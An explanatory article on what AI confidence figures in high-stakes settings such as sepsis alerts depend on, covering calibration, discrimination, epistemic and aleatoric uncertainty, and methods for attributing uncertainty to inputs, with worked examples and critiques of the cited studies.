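# Showing what an AI model's confidence depends on in high-stakes decisions

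## What a confidence figure says and what it can depend on

AI systems that advise doctors, fact-checkers or analysts often attach a confidence figure to their advice. This number or label is meant to give the chance that a particular output is correct. The figure is calculated, and a dependency is any input, source or assumption that, if changed, would change the figure. Displays usually show the figure without its dependencies.

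In an invented example, a warning system on a hospital ward shows "sepsis, 50%" beside a patient's name. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delaying treatment increases the risk of death. The 50% depends on an input, a source and an assumption. The input is a raised level of lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. The source is a transfer note in which another hospital reported a suspected infection. The assumption, built in by the developers, is that 10% of the patients on the ward have sepsis. The lactate reading could be a laboratory error, the note could repeat somebody's early guess, and the true share on this ward could be 2%. A nurse can draw more blood and a doctor can call the other hospital, but nobody can check the 10% at the bedside, and few would know that the system uses it.

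Real sepsis scores have dependencies of this sort. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a widely used model from the software company Epic on 198,494 hospital encounters. The model gives scores from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. The share of encounters that counted as sepsis was 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2%, depending on which of three established definitions was used. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the same product at four US health systems, each with a locally tuned version. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set its alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37.

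### Where the figures come from

A classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, usually computes a probability for each class. The probability of the class it selects then serves as the confidence figure. But *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers also build confidence scores from other measures of uncertainty.

Entropy is one such measure. It condenses a whole set of probabilities into a single number, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives it in the standard form:

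H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes y. Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. If sepsis and no sepsis each have probability 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.47 bits, and if the outcome is certain, it is zero. A patient with a 90% chance of sepsis and a patient with a 10% chance have the same entropy, so a doctor can learn from it how uncertain the prediction is, but not which outcome is more likely.

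Developers can also train several models for the same task and compare them. In such an ensemble, the average of the models' probabilities gives the prediction, and the variance among them estimates its uncertainty (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026, *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*).

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask for one. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability from 0 to 100 with each answer. This is stated confidence, which the model produces as text, and they caution that it may partly reflect the framing of the prompt. It differs from the probabilities that the model computes internally for each token, a word or piece of a word. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes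 two alternatives to asking. One takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities in an answer. The other samples the same question many times and takes the share of the most frequent answer, so seven matching answers in ten give 0.7. These figures can differ for the same answer, and there is no settled ranking of them. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), whether stated or token confidence looks better can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers stay the same.

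### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence figures are calibrated when they match how often the outputs are correct. For example, about 80% of all outputs with a figure of 80% are correct. Calibration is a property of many outputs together, not of any single output. Discrimination is how well the figures separate correct outputs from wrong ones, whether or not the figures are calibrated. The C-statistic is a common measure of discrimination. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* defines it using all possible pairs of one person with a medical condition and one person without it. The C-statistic is the share of these pairs in which the person with the condition has the higher predicted probability. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Many papers report the same quantity as AUROC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms.

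A system can have either property without the other. Suppose ten patients are on the ward, exactly one of them has sepsis, and two systems each give every patient a confidence figure for sepsis.

| | Patient with sepsis | Each of the nine others | Average figure | C-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.5 (nine ties) |
| System B | 90% | 60% | 63% | 1.0 (nine of nine pairs in order) |

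System A is perfectly calibrated, since one patient in ten has sepsis, but it is useless for deciding whom to examine. System B picks out the right patient every time, but anyone who reads its 60% as a probability will treat nine healthy people. A single overall score can hide this difference. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between figure and outcome, is 0.09 for System A and 0.325 for System B. Lower is better, so System A scores better even though it cannot tell any two patients apart. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) advises evaluators to examine discrimination and calibration separately, along with clinical usefulness.

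Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found a real example of System B. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and state its chance of settling each one. After an audit, 87 remained. The average stated chance was 0.617, but the model solved nine, a rate of 0.103. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Yet its figures ranked the problems better than random, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly use these figures to choose which problems to try first, but would be badly misled about the chance of success. The ranking result is less secure than the overconfidence, because the model solved only nine problems, some of the problems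 shared a method of proof, and the model had picked only problems that it rated at 50% or above.

Accuracy is also separate from calibration. In *ConfidenceBench*, the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated by Brier score, but the gap was tiny, since its score and Claude Opus 4.6's both round to 0.103. A more telling result is that five of the fifteen models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing randomly on four-option questions and reporting 25% confidence.

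Discrimination can also depend on things that a headline number leaves out. Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.89 for the Epic model under one definition of sepsis. When they counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, it fell to 0.75. A lactate order often means that staff already suspect sepsis, so some of the model's apparent skill may come from scores produced after they did. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the same kind of restriction lowered the AUROC by at most 0.02, so the size of the effect varies with the setting or the method.

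### Uncertainty that more data can reduce

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, so more data or a better model could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the outcome itself. Two patients with identical readings may fare differently, for example, and better training on the same inputs cannot remove that uncertainty.

The same confidence figure can reflect either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. If the ward's system were an ensemble of four models, it would display 50% both when all four give 50% and when two give 10% and two give 90%. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) states the usual interpretation, which is that strong disagreement among the members signals epistemic uncertainty, while high average entropy within the members signals aleatoric uncertainty. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit in both cases. When the members agree, each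 also has an entropy of 1 bit, so none of the uncertainty counts as epistemic. When they are divided, each has only 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits count as epistemic.

A divided ensemble suggests that the models had too little data on patients like this one. The doctor then has reason to discount the figure and ask a colleague who has seen such cases, while the developers collect more of them. When the members agree on 50%, more training on the same input variables will not help. The doctor can order a different test, wait and watch, or decide at even odds whether to treat. A different test can help because it changes the inputs, and uncertainty is irreducible only relative to the inputs used. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that a patient's estimated risk is the frequency of the event among people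 with the same recorded characteristics, so recording other characteristics puts the patient in another group with another risk.

Barreñada and colleagues also divide epistemic uncertainty by origin. Estimation uncertainty comes from the particular sample of training patients, model uncertainty from choices such as the type of algorithm, and applicability uncertainty from differences in how hospitals measure things and whom they treat. To compare their sizes, they trained 59,400 models on ovarian tumour data and applied them all to the same 100 patients. When only the sample of 10,000 training patients varied, the middle 95% of a patient's risk estimates spanned 0.04 on average. When the modelling choices, the measurements and the hospital that supplied the data also varied, the average span was 0.39, and for one patient it was 0.99. Discrimination across the group stayed between 0.92 and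 0.93. A model can therefore perform well on a population and still give an individual a nearly arbitrary figure, and here the modelling choices and hospital differences contributed more to that than the size of the sample. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* describes the same pattern for deep vein thrombosis, where five types of model had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.84 but their risk estimates for the same patient varied widely.

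An interval around the figure conveys part of this. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites a head-injury calculator that gives one hypothetical patient a 0.59 risk of a bad outcome, with an interval from 0.477 to 0.693. Every value in that interval means high risk, so the uncertainty doesn't change the decision. The paper contrasts this with an interval from 0.081 to 0.891, which would give a doctor little basis for a decision. But such intervals cover only estimation uncertainty, the part that shrank to 0.04 in the ovarian data.

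The split into aleatoric and epistemic parts is shaky. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows that researchers use each word for several different quantities, and that the entropy calculation above only estimates how much collecting more data would help, sometimes very poorly. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) argues that bias in the models makes common methods overstate the aleatoric part and understate the epistemic part. In the ward, if all four models share the 10% assumption and it is wrong, they can agree closely on a wrong figure, and the remaining uncertainty will look irreducible.

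### Why this prediction, why this confidence, and what would change it

A doctor who sees "sepsis, 50%" may want to know why the system predicts sepsis, why its confidence is 50% and not 90%, or what would change that confidence. Most work on explaining AI has addressed the first question.

On the ward, the answers can differ. The system may flag sepsis mainly because of the lactate reading, while the confidence figure may be no higher than 50% mainly because of the transfer note. Few training patients arrived with such notes, and the members of the ensemble differ in how much weight they give a reported infection. Uncertainty attribution methods, which score each input feature by its contribution to the uncertainty, are meant to identify causes of this second kind. Changing the 10% assumption may affect the figure more than changing either the lactate reading or the transfer note. That assumption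 is the same for every patient and is not an input feature, so a method that scores only input features will not score it.

A model's confidence can also change while its prediction stays the same. In an example from Le and colleagues, a model predicts that a 63-year-old service worker earns less than $50,000, with a confidence score of 57.8%. Changing the occupation to manager lowers the score to 30.1% but does not change the prediction. The score cannot be an ordinary class probability, because a model choosing between two classes would normally not pick one with a probability of 30.1%. An explanation of the prediction alone would not show how much the confidence depends on occupation.

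### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's attitude to a system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the user adopts the system's advice. Overreliance means adopting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's reliability, and researchers usually detect it in experiments through overreliance. Trust and reliance do not always rise and fall together. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have no choice.

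Higher trust does not by itself mean better decisions. Suppose a system gives doctors 100 pieces of advice, 80 right and 20 wrong, and they decide correctly only when they follow right advice or reject wrong advice. At first they follow 70 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones, which makes 82 correct decisions. A new display then raises their trust, and they follow 78 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. Correct decisions fall to 80 and overreliance more than doubles, but a questionnaire about trust would show only that trust had risen.

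Counting how often doctors agree with wrong advice can overstate how often they follow the system, because some may have already settled on the same wrong answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 therefore had participants decide first, then see the advice, then revise if they wished.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Researchers can find out what changes a model's confidence figure by calculation alone. They can replace the lactate reading, recompute the figure, and report the difference without involving a doctor. Sensitivity tests can do the same for sources and assumptions, and may be the only option for outsiders who cannot inspect a language model's internal computation. None of these calculations shows what a doctor will do on seeing the result. Schiller and colleagues repeat a common distinction in explanation research between evaluating the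 model's behaviour alone, evaluating with people on simplified tasks, and evaluating with real users doing the real job. Only experiments with people can show how a display affects decisions, and they show this only for the people and tasks tested. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. Studies of professional practice are closest to real use on the ward, but they seldom hold everything else constant, so a change in decisions after a new display is introduced may have another cause.

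## Calculating which inputs a model's uncertainty comes from

An explanation of a prediction can leave out the input that makes the prediction uncertain. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the outcome follows a bell curve whose centre is set by one input, X, and whose width is set by another, Z. The best prediction is always X, so a standard explanation attributes the prediction entirely to X, even though Z alone determines how far the outcome is likely to fall from it.

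Researchers can calculate what an input like Z contributes to a model's uncertainty in several ways. They can search for a similar case in which the model's confidence would be different. They can also score each feature by how much the members of an ensemble disagree about it, how much entropy it removes, or how badly a network reconstructs it. These calculations can give different answers for the same patient because they define uncertainty differently.

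### Searching for an input with a different confidence figure

A counterfactual explanation of confidence describes a change in the inputs that would have brought the model's confidence to a given level. The most direct search changes the inputs in whatever direction lowers uncertainty fastest, but it can produce an input unlike any real case. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) show this in *Getting a CLUE* with an image of a handwritten digit. This change made the model more certain, but the new image looked like noise. They compare such results to telling someone that a bank would have approved their loan if their age had been −10.

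Their own method, Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations or CLUE, confines the search to plausible inputs. (A later method for language models is also named CLUE.) They designed it for Bayesian neural networks, which keep a range of plausible values for each internal weight. It needs a second network, an autoencoder, which learns from real cases how to compress an input and restore it. The search has five steps:

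1. The encoder compresses the original input, x₀, into a short list of numbers, z.
2. The decoder turns z back into a full input, μ(z), which usually resembles a real case.
3. The model processes μ(z), and its output has an uncertainty H. This is the entropy if the model predicts classes and the standard deviation if it predicts a number.
4. An optimiser adjusts z to reduce the sum L(z) = H(y | μ(z)) + d(μ(z), x₀), where d is the distance from the original input.
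5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, at most 35 times, until L stops falling. The decoder then turns the final z into the counterfactual.

The distance d is the sum of the absolute changes in the features, multiplied by a weight. With a low weight, the search can make large changes for a small drop in uncertainty. Antorán and colleagues chose a weight that made the uncertainty and distance terms similar in size, but a different weight can produce a different explanation for the same patient. Their display also omits some of the changes the search finds, because it highlights a continuous feature only if the feature moved by at least 15 percentile points relative to the training data.

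An uncertain prediction usually has several counterfactuals. If the ward's system is uncertain because a patient has high lactate but a normal temperature, either a lower lactate or a higher temperature might reduce its uncertainty. A doctor who sees only one of these may wrongly conclude that the other inputs don't matter. Antorán and colleagues find alternatives by adding a little random noise to the starting z and repeating the search. *δ-CLUE* (2021) collects a diverse set of counterfactuals within a fixed distance of the original, and *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a version that summarises them for people who audit a model.

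Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* that biases in the generating network, which in CLUE is the autoencoder, can also affect the explanation. If the autoencoder's training data included few young patients, for example, CLUE might explain the model's uncertainty about a young patient by raising the patient's age.

In their main experiments, Antorán and colleagues put no penalty on changing the prediction, so CLUE could lower the uncertainty by moving to a case that the model classifies differently. The method of Le and colleagues keeps the predicted class fixed. The user chooses a target confidence T, and the search looks for the input x′ that minimises

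‖x − x′‖ + |U(x′) − T|

The first term is the distance between x′ and the original input x. It divides the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread, so that changes in age and in hours worked are comparable. The second term is the gap between the new confidence score, U(x′), and the target. The new score must also lie beyond the target, and x′ must stay on the same side of the class boundary as x.

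In the income example, the service worker's score was 57.8%, and Le and colleagues set the target at 45%. Changing the occupation to skilled specialty lowered the score to 42.1%, and changing it to manager lowered the score to 30.1%.

The score can fall below 50% without a change of prediction because it is a margin between two probabilities. An earlier version of the work, *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022), defines it as the probability of the more likely class minus the probability of the other. With two classes, that is

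U(x) = |2P(x) − 1|

where P(x) is the probability of either class. A score of zero means that both classes have a probability of 50%. The model therefore keeps its prediction as long as the score stays above zero. Solving the formula for the probability of the predicted class gives these figures:

| Occupation | Confidence score | Probability that income is below $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Service | 57.8% | 79% |
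| Skilled specialty | 42.1% | 71% |
| Manager | 30.1% | 65% |

Reading 57.8% as the chance that the prediction is correct understates the model's own estimate, which is 79%. The margin also doubles every change in probability. In an example from the 2022 version, changing a person's marital status from divorced or widowed to married lowers the margin from 91.5% to 43.6%, while the probability falls only from 96% to 72%.

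Le and colleagues also draw graphs that show the score for every value of one feature. The graphs make it easy to see where confidence is highest, while a table of counterfactuals can show changes in several features at once. They tested both formats with users. Neither format shows what would happen if somebody changed the feature in real life. Antorán and colleagues point out that their counterfactuals make no causal assumptions, and neither do those of Le and colleagues. A counterfactual with lower lactate describes a different patient, so it doesn't give a doctor a reason to lower this patient's lactate.

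### Measuring disagreement within an ensemble

Counterfactuals don't divide the uncertainty among the features. Uncertainty attribution does, and the method of Bley and colleagues does it for ensembles. They measure uncertainty as the variance of the members' predictions:

s² = (1/M) Σ (yₘ − ȳ)²

Here M is the number of models, yₘ is the prediction of model m, and ȳ is the average prediction. The method first uses an ordinary attribution technique to split each model's prediction into contributions from the features. It then calculates how those contributions vary between models.

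Suppose three models predict a risk from two features, A and B.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Contribution of B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0267 |
| Prediction | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0267 |

On average, A and B contribute equally to the prediction. But A's contribution is the same in every model, so all the variance comes from B. An explanation of the uncertainty would therefore show only B, even though an explanation of the prediction would give both features equal weight.

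The calculation gets harder when the models disagree about both features. Suppose A contributes 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in the three models, while B's contributions stay as they were. The predictions are now 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, with a variance of 0.0067. The variance of A's contributions is 0.0067 and that of B's is 0.0267, which add up to 0.033, five times the variance of the predictions. The sum is too large because the models that give more to A give less to B, so their disagreements partly cancel. This can happen when two features carry similar information. For example, one model may rely on lactate and another on blood pressure, yet both models predict a similar risk for a patient when both measurements are abnormal.

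The covariance accounts for the cancellation. It is negative when one contribution tends to rise as the other falls, and here it is −0.0133. For two features, the full formula is

s² = Var(A) + Var(B) + 2 Cov(A, B)

which gives 0.0067 + 0.0267 − 0.0267 = 0.0067, as it should. With more features, the method produces a table with an entry for every pair. Bley and colleagues prove that all the entries add up to the variance of the prediction, provided that the contributions within each model add up to that model's prediction.

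Few doctors could use such a table, so Bley and colleagues offer two ways to reduce it to one score per feature. The simpler one keeps only each feature's own variance, while the other also adds the feature's share of the covariances.

| | Score of A | Score of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own variance only | 0.0067 | 0.0267 | 0.0333 |
| Own variance and share of covariances | −0.0067 | 0.0133 | 0.0067 |

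A adds to the uncertainty in the first row but reduces it in the second, where its variation offsets B's. When contributions offset each other, separate scores are a poor guide to what would reduce the uncertainty. A developer might decide to collect more data about B because it has the higher score in both rows. But if new data led all three models in the second row to give B a contribution of 0.3, their predictions would be 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the variance would still be 0.0067. If they all gave A the same contribution instead, the variance would rise to 0.0267. It would fall to zero only if the models gave matching contributions for both inputs.

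Bley and colleagues tested the method on regression datasets and found that its scores were considerably more faithful than those from ordinary attribution techniques applied directly to the variance. In one demonstration, they used the scores to find gaps in the training data, and filling those gaps produced a more accurate model. However, the method explains only the disagreement between the models, so it cannot reveal an error they all share, such as a wrong assumption about how common sepsis is.

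### Dividing up entropy with Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Watson and colleagues treat the features as players and the removal of uncertainty as the payoff. The score of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes j, d is the number of features, and v(S) is the value of knowing the features in S. Each term measures how much j adds to S. The factorials weight the terms so that φⱼ is the average of what j adds over all the orders in which the features could be learned one at a time. Watson and colleagues set v(S) to −H(Y | x_S), the negative of the entropy left in the outcome Y once the features in S are known, so a feature that reduces entropy gets a positive score.

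For example, suppose two independent inputs are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

| Known inputs | Remaining entropy of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 bit |
| First only | 1 bit |
| Second only | 1 bit |
| Both | 0 bits |

Somebody who learns the two inputs one at a time, in either order, gains nothing from the one they learn first and one bit from the one they learn second. Averaged over both orders, each input gets half a bit. This divides the credit fairly, but it could mislead someone who can run only one test into thinking that either test would remove half the uncertainty, when one test alone would remove none.

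Scores can also be negative for a patient whose results are informative. The ward's system starts by assuming that 10% of patients have sepsis, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.47 bits. The lactate reading and the transfer note raise this patient's probability to 50%, which corresponds to 1 bit. The two inputs' scores must therefore add up to −0.53 bits, meaning that together they increased the uncertainty. The arithmetic is correct, because sepsis went from unlikely to as likely as not, but a doctor could easily take the negative scores to mean that the readings are poor.

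The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because 20 features form more than a million sets and each set needs its own estimate of the remaining entropy. Training a separate model for each set is usually impractical. A faster version uses only the full model. It replaces the features outside S with values from other cases, computes the model's entropy each time and takes the average. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) uses this version.

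The version that takes less computation produces scores that add up to the difference between the model's entropy for this patient and its average entropy over all patients. In the example with two bits, a model given both inputs is always certain. Its entropy is therefore zero in every case, and both inputs score zero, although each scored half a bit before. Both sets of scores are Shapley values of entropy, so a label that gives only the method's name would not distinguish them. The label should also state which part of the uncertainty the scores refer to. Watson and colleagues apply their method to total entropy and, when they have an ensemble, separately to its epistemic and aleatoric parts.

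Koenen and colleagues extend the approach to models that predict several things in order, such as a patient's temperature at noon and at 1 p.m. They define three levels of score:

- The marginal level explains the uncertainty of each prediction separately.
- The sequential level explains the uncertainty that remains in each prediction once the earlier outcomes are known.
- The joint level explains the uncertainty of all the predictions together.

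For each feature, the sequential scores add up to the joint score, but the marginal scores can miss an effect entirely. Suppose a model predicts two fair bits, and an input determines whether they are always equal or independent, with each case equally common. Each bit has an entropy of 1 either way, so the input's marginal scores are zero. Together, the bits have an entropy of 1 when they are equal and 2 when they are independent. The average is 1.5, so the input's joint score is −0.5 or +0.5, respectively. On a hospital ward, such an input could distinguish a brief fever from one that lasts all afternoon, even if the uncertainty at each hour is the same.

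All these scores apply to one case at a time. Variance-based sensitivity indices, a related tool, describe the effect of each input over a whole population.

### Weighting reconstruction errors by importance

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) presents egRUE, a method that estimates uncertainty without an ensemble. It is based on the idea that a model is unreliable for patients who differ from those in its training data. The prediction network has an encoder, which compresses the patient's features, and a predictor, which turns the compressed version into a diagnosis. egRUE adds a decoder trained to restore the original features from the same compressed version. Because the decoder learned from the training patients, it should make larger errors on unfamiliar ones.

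For each feature j, the score is

ζⱼ = |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ| × ωⱼ

where xⱼ is the true value, x̂ⱼ is the reconstructed value, and ωⱼ is the feature's share of importance in the prediction. The importance comes from expected gradients, a technique that averages how strongly the output responds to the feature over many comparison cases. The shares add up to 1, so the sum of the scores, which serves as the overall uncertainty, is a weighted average of the reconstruction errors. It is not a probability.

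In the paper's main example, the model screens a 71-year-old man for lung cancer and wrongly predicts that he has it. The overall uncertainty is 0.916, of which 0.48 comes from the feature "smoker", 0.24 from his sex, 0.11 from alcohol and 0.07 from his age. An oncologist took this to mean that doctors needed to know how much he smoked, not just whether he did. The calculation did not test this interpretation, though it is medically sensible. A score of 0.48 means that the network reconstructed the smoking entry badly and relied on it heavily. Researchers would have to add the number of cigarettes to the data and retrain the model to find out whether it would reduce the uncertainty.

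Reconstruction error can also miss aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the training data contained many patients with nearly identical records, half of whom had cancer. The decoder would reconstruct such a record almost perfectly, so the score would be low, even though the prediction could be no better than chance.

Wang and colleagues compared egRUE with other estimates of uncertainty on four medical datasets. Two came from a health study in Singapore and had, after preparation, 17,464 participants for lung cancer and 20,689 for colorectal cancer. The other two were retinal scans and images of blood cells. The researchers report that egRUE consistently outperforms existing methods, but on the two cancer datasets its advantage over ordinary entropy is small or absent.

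| Dataset | Measure | egRUE | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Correlation with the size of the error | 0.688 | 0.676 |
| Lung cancer | AUROC for detecting wrong predictions | 0.835 | 0.814 |
| Colorectal cancer | Correlation with the size of the error | 0.602 | 0.703 |
| Colorectal cancer | AUROC for detecting wrong predictions | 0.812 | 0.812 |

The lung cancer results also varied considerably over ten repetitions, with standard deviations of 0.101 and 0.078 for the two AUROCs. The paper's headline 151–330% gain in correlation is compared with deep ensembles, which did badly here. On the colorectal data, their uncertainty was negatively correlated with error.

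egRUE did better on the images, with an AUROC of 0.930 for detecting wrong predictions on blood cells. However, half of the blood cell test images came from a different collection than the training images, and egRUE could separate the two collections almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. Some of its success at finding errors may therefore come from recognising where an image came from. That is useful if a hospital buys a new microscope, but less so for telling hard cases from easy ones on the old one.

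These comparisons assess the overall uncertainty more than the scores for individual features. To check the scores, Wang and colleagues removed the features that egRUE marked as most uncertain and retrained the model. On the colorectal data, this model kept a higher and steadier AUROC than one retrained after removing features by reconstruction error alone. They take this as a sign that the features egRUE marked were truly uncertain. In a similar test on blood cells, egRUE scored 0.148 and versions with other importance techniques scored between 0.133 and 0.144, so the choice of technique made little difference.

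They also claim a mathematical guarantee. For some positive constants ℓ and r, the error of every prediction f(x) should lie between two multiples of its uncertainty σ(x):

ℓ σ(x) ≤ |y − f(x)| ≤ r σ(x)

The guarantee should not reassure a hospital about a real system. Its proof assumes a well-trained network in which every layer is linear, has the same width, and can be inverted, meaning that its input can always be recovered from its output. A model that turns 20 features into one cancer probability doesn't satisfy this, because many different patients get the same probability. The guarantee also implies that a perfectly reconstructed patient gets a perfectly correct prediction, which cannot hold for two people with identical records if only one of them has cancer. Finally, the proof divides by the smallest importance weight, but egRUE gives a weight of zero to any feature that the prediction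 ignores, which makes the upper limit infinite.

### Testing whether the scores are right

Nobody knows the true sources of uncertainty for a real patient, so researchers cannot check the scores against a right answer. Antorán and colleagues used artificial data instead. They trained a generating network on a real dataset and treated it as the truth, since they could calculate the exact probability of every outcome from it. They then trained a new model on data from the generator, produced counterfactuals for uncertain cases, and checked whether the uncertainty had also fallen under the generator's exact probabilities. A counterfactual that only exploits a quirk of the model fails this test. CLUE outperformed the alternatives, although this result is for artificial data.

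Schiller and colleagues assembled a wider set of tests for feature scores:

- **Feature flipping** replaces the features with the highest scores, one after another, and measures the uncertainty each time. If the scores are faithful, the uncertainty should fall quickly.
- **Repeatability** compares the scores from several runs on the same input.
- **Stability** compares the scores for slightly altered inputs whose overall uncertainty is nearly the same. Similar inputs should have similar scores.
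- **Conveyance** checks whether uncertainty that researchers add on purpose appears in the scores.

The main conveyance test on tabular data moves one feature to four standard deviations above its average and checks whether it rises in the ranking. The result is the change in rank divided by the original rank. A rise from eighth to second place gives 0.75, and a fall from second to sixth gives −2. A second conveyance test compares the scores with a mathematical approximation of how randomness inside the network should spread to them.

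The study applied the tests to two small problems, Wine Quality, a table with 11 features, and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each, it trained five versions of a model on different parts of the data and examined 100 cases per version. It switched off random parts of one network on each run and treated the runs as separate models, instead of training an ensemble. It computed scores with the method of Bley and colleagues but kept only each feature's own variance, so the scores leave out any offsetting between features.

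The attribution techniques fall into two groups. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) follow the calculations inside the network and give the same result every time for the same network. SHAP and LIME, in the versions tested, alter the inputs at random and observe the output. The method of Bley and colleagues requires techniques of the first group. With the second, the contributions vary from run to run even when the models agree, and that variation gets counted as uncertainty. Schiller and colleagues included SHAP and LIME on purpose, to see whether the tests would expose them. These are the results for Wine Quality when they switched off random neurons:

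| Test | LRP | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability of the ranking (higher is better) | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Repeatability by cosine similarity (higher is better) | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Feature flipping (lower is better) | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Stability (lower is better) | 24.1 | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Change in rank of the altered feature (higher is better) | 0.715 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |

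SHAP's and LIME's rankings of the features changed almost completely from one run to the next, but cosine similarity, which compares the scores themselves, showed little of this change. This is probably because both methods gave all 11 features nearly equal scores, so small random differences could reorder the ranking while leaving the scores almost the same. Feature flipping, the usual test of faithfulness, hardly distinguished SHAP and LIME from the other methods. SHAP had the best stability score, so anyone who ran only that test would have chosen a method whose rankings were close to random.

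On MNIST, all the techniques failed the main conveyance test. Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of patches in each image, which should have raised those patches in the ranking but lowered them instead. The experiment cannot show whether the scores are poor or inverting colours is a bad way to add uncertainty. Feature flipping has a similar weakness. Replacing a patient's lactate with a typical value may create a combination of readings that was absent from the model's training data, which adds new uncertainty when the uncertainty should drop.

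Schiller and colleagues also checked whether different methods do well on the same cases. They correlated the methods' test results across cases, for eight measures on two datasets, and 12 of the 16 average correlations were below 0.5. For feature flipping, the correlation was 0.821 on Wine Quality but 0.036 on MNIST. The two kinds of conveyance test hardly correlated with each other. Schiller and colleagues expect low agreement when methods work differently, and present the experiments as illustrations of their tests, not as general findings. Results on two simple datasets cannot show how the methods would perform on hospital records.

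### What one method's output can tell a clinician

Suppose the ward's display shows a bar chart under "sepsis, 50%", with the transfer note as the largest source of uncertainty. If the chart comes from a technique that samples at random, another run might put lactate first. A doctor can't tell from a single chart whether the ranking would change, but developers can check before they install the system by repeating the calculation on the same patients.

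Even if the chart is repeatable, a good average test result is weak evidence that the chart is right for this patient. The low correlations mean that one method often does well on a case where another does not. They don't show how often two methods rank the same feature first, because Schiller and colleagues compared test results, not rankings. The doctor therefore has no basis for assuming that a second method would also rank the transfer note first. Calling the other hospital would still be reasonable, since it takes little effort and might correct an error. Skipping a second lactate test because the bar for lactate was short would be less reasonable.

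*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes withholding the explanation of a prediction when epistemic uncertainty is high and reporting instead that the model has too little data on such cases. When epistemic uncertainty is low, the pape​r recommends a counterfactual if aleatoric uncertainty is high and feature scores if it is low. High aleatoric uncertainty means the patient lies near the boundary between the classes, so a counterfactual is easy to find because a small change is enough to alter the prediction. Feature scores tend to be more stable when aleatoric uncertainty is low. The paper's experiments support both parts of this rule. Antorán and colleagues also advise against explaining an uncertain prediction, but they would explain the uncertainty instead. That explanation still relies on the model where it has little data, so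 it may be least reliable in the cases where a doctor most needs it.

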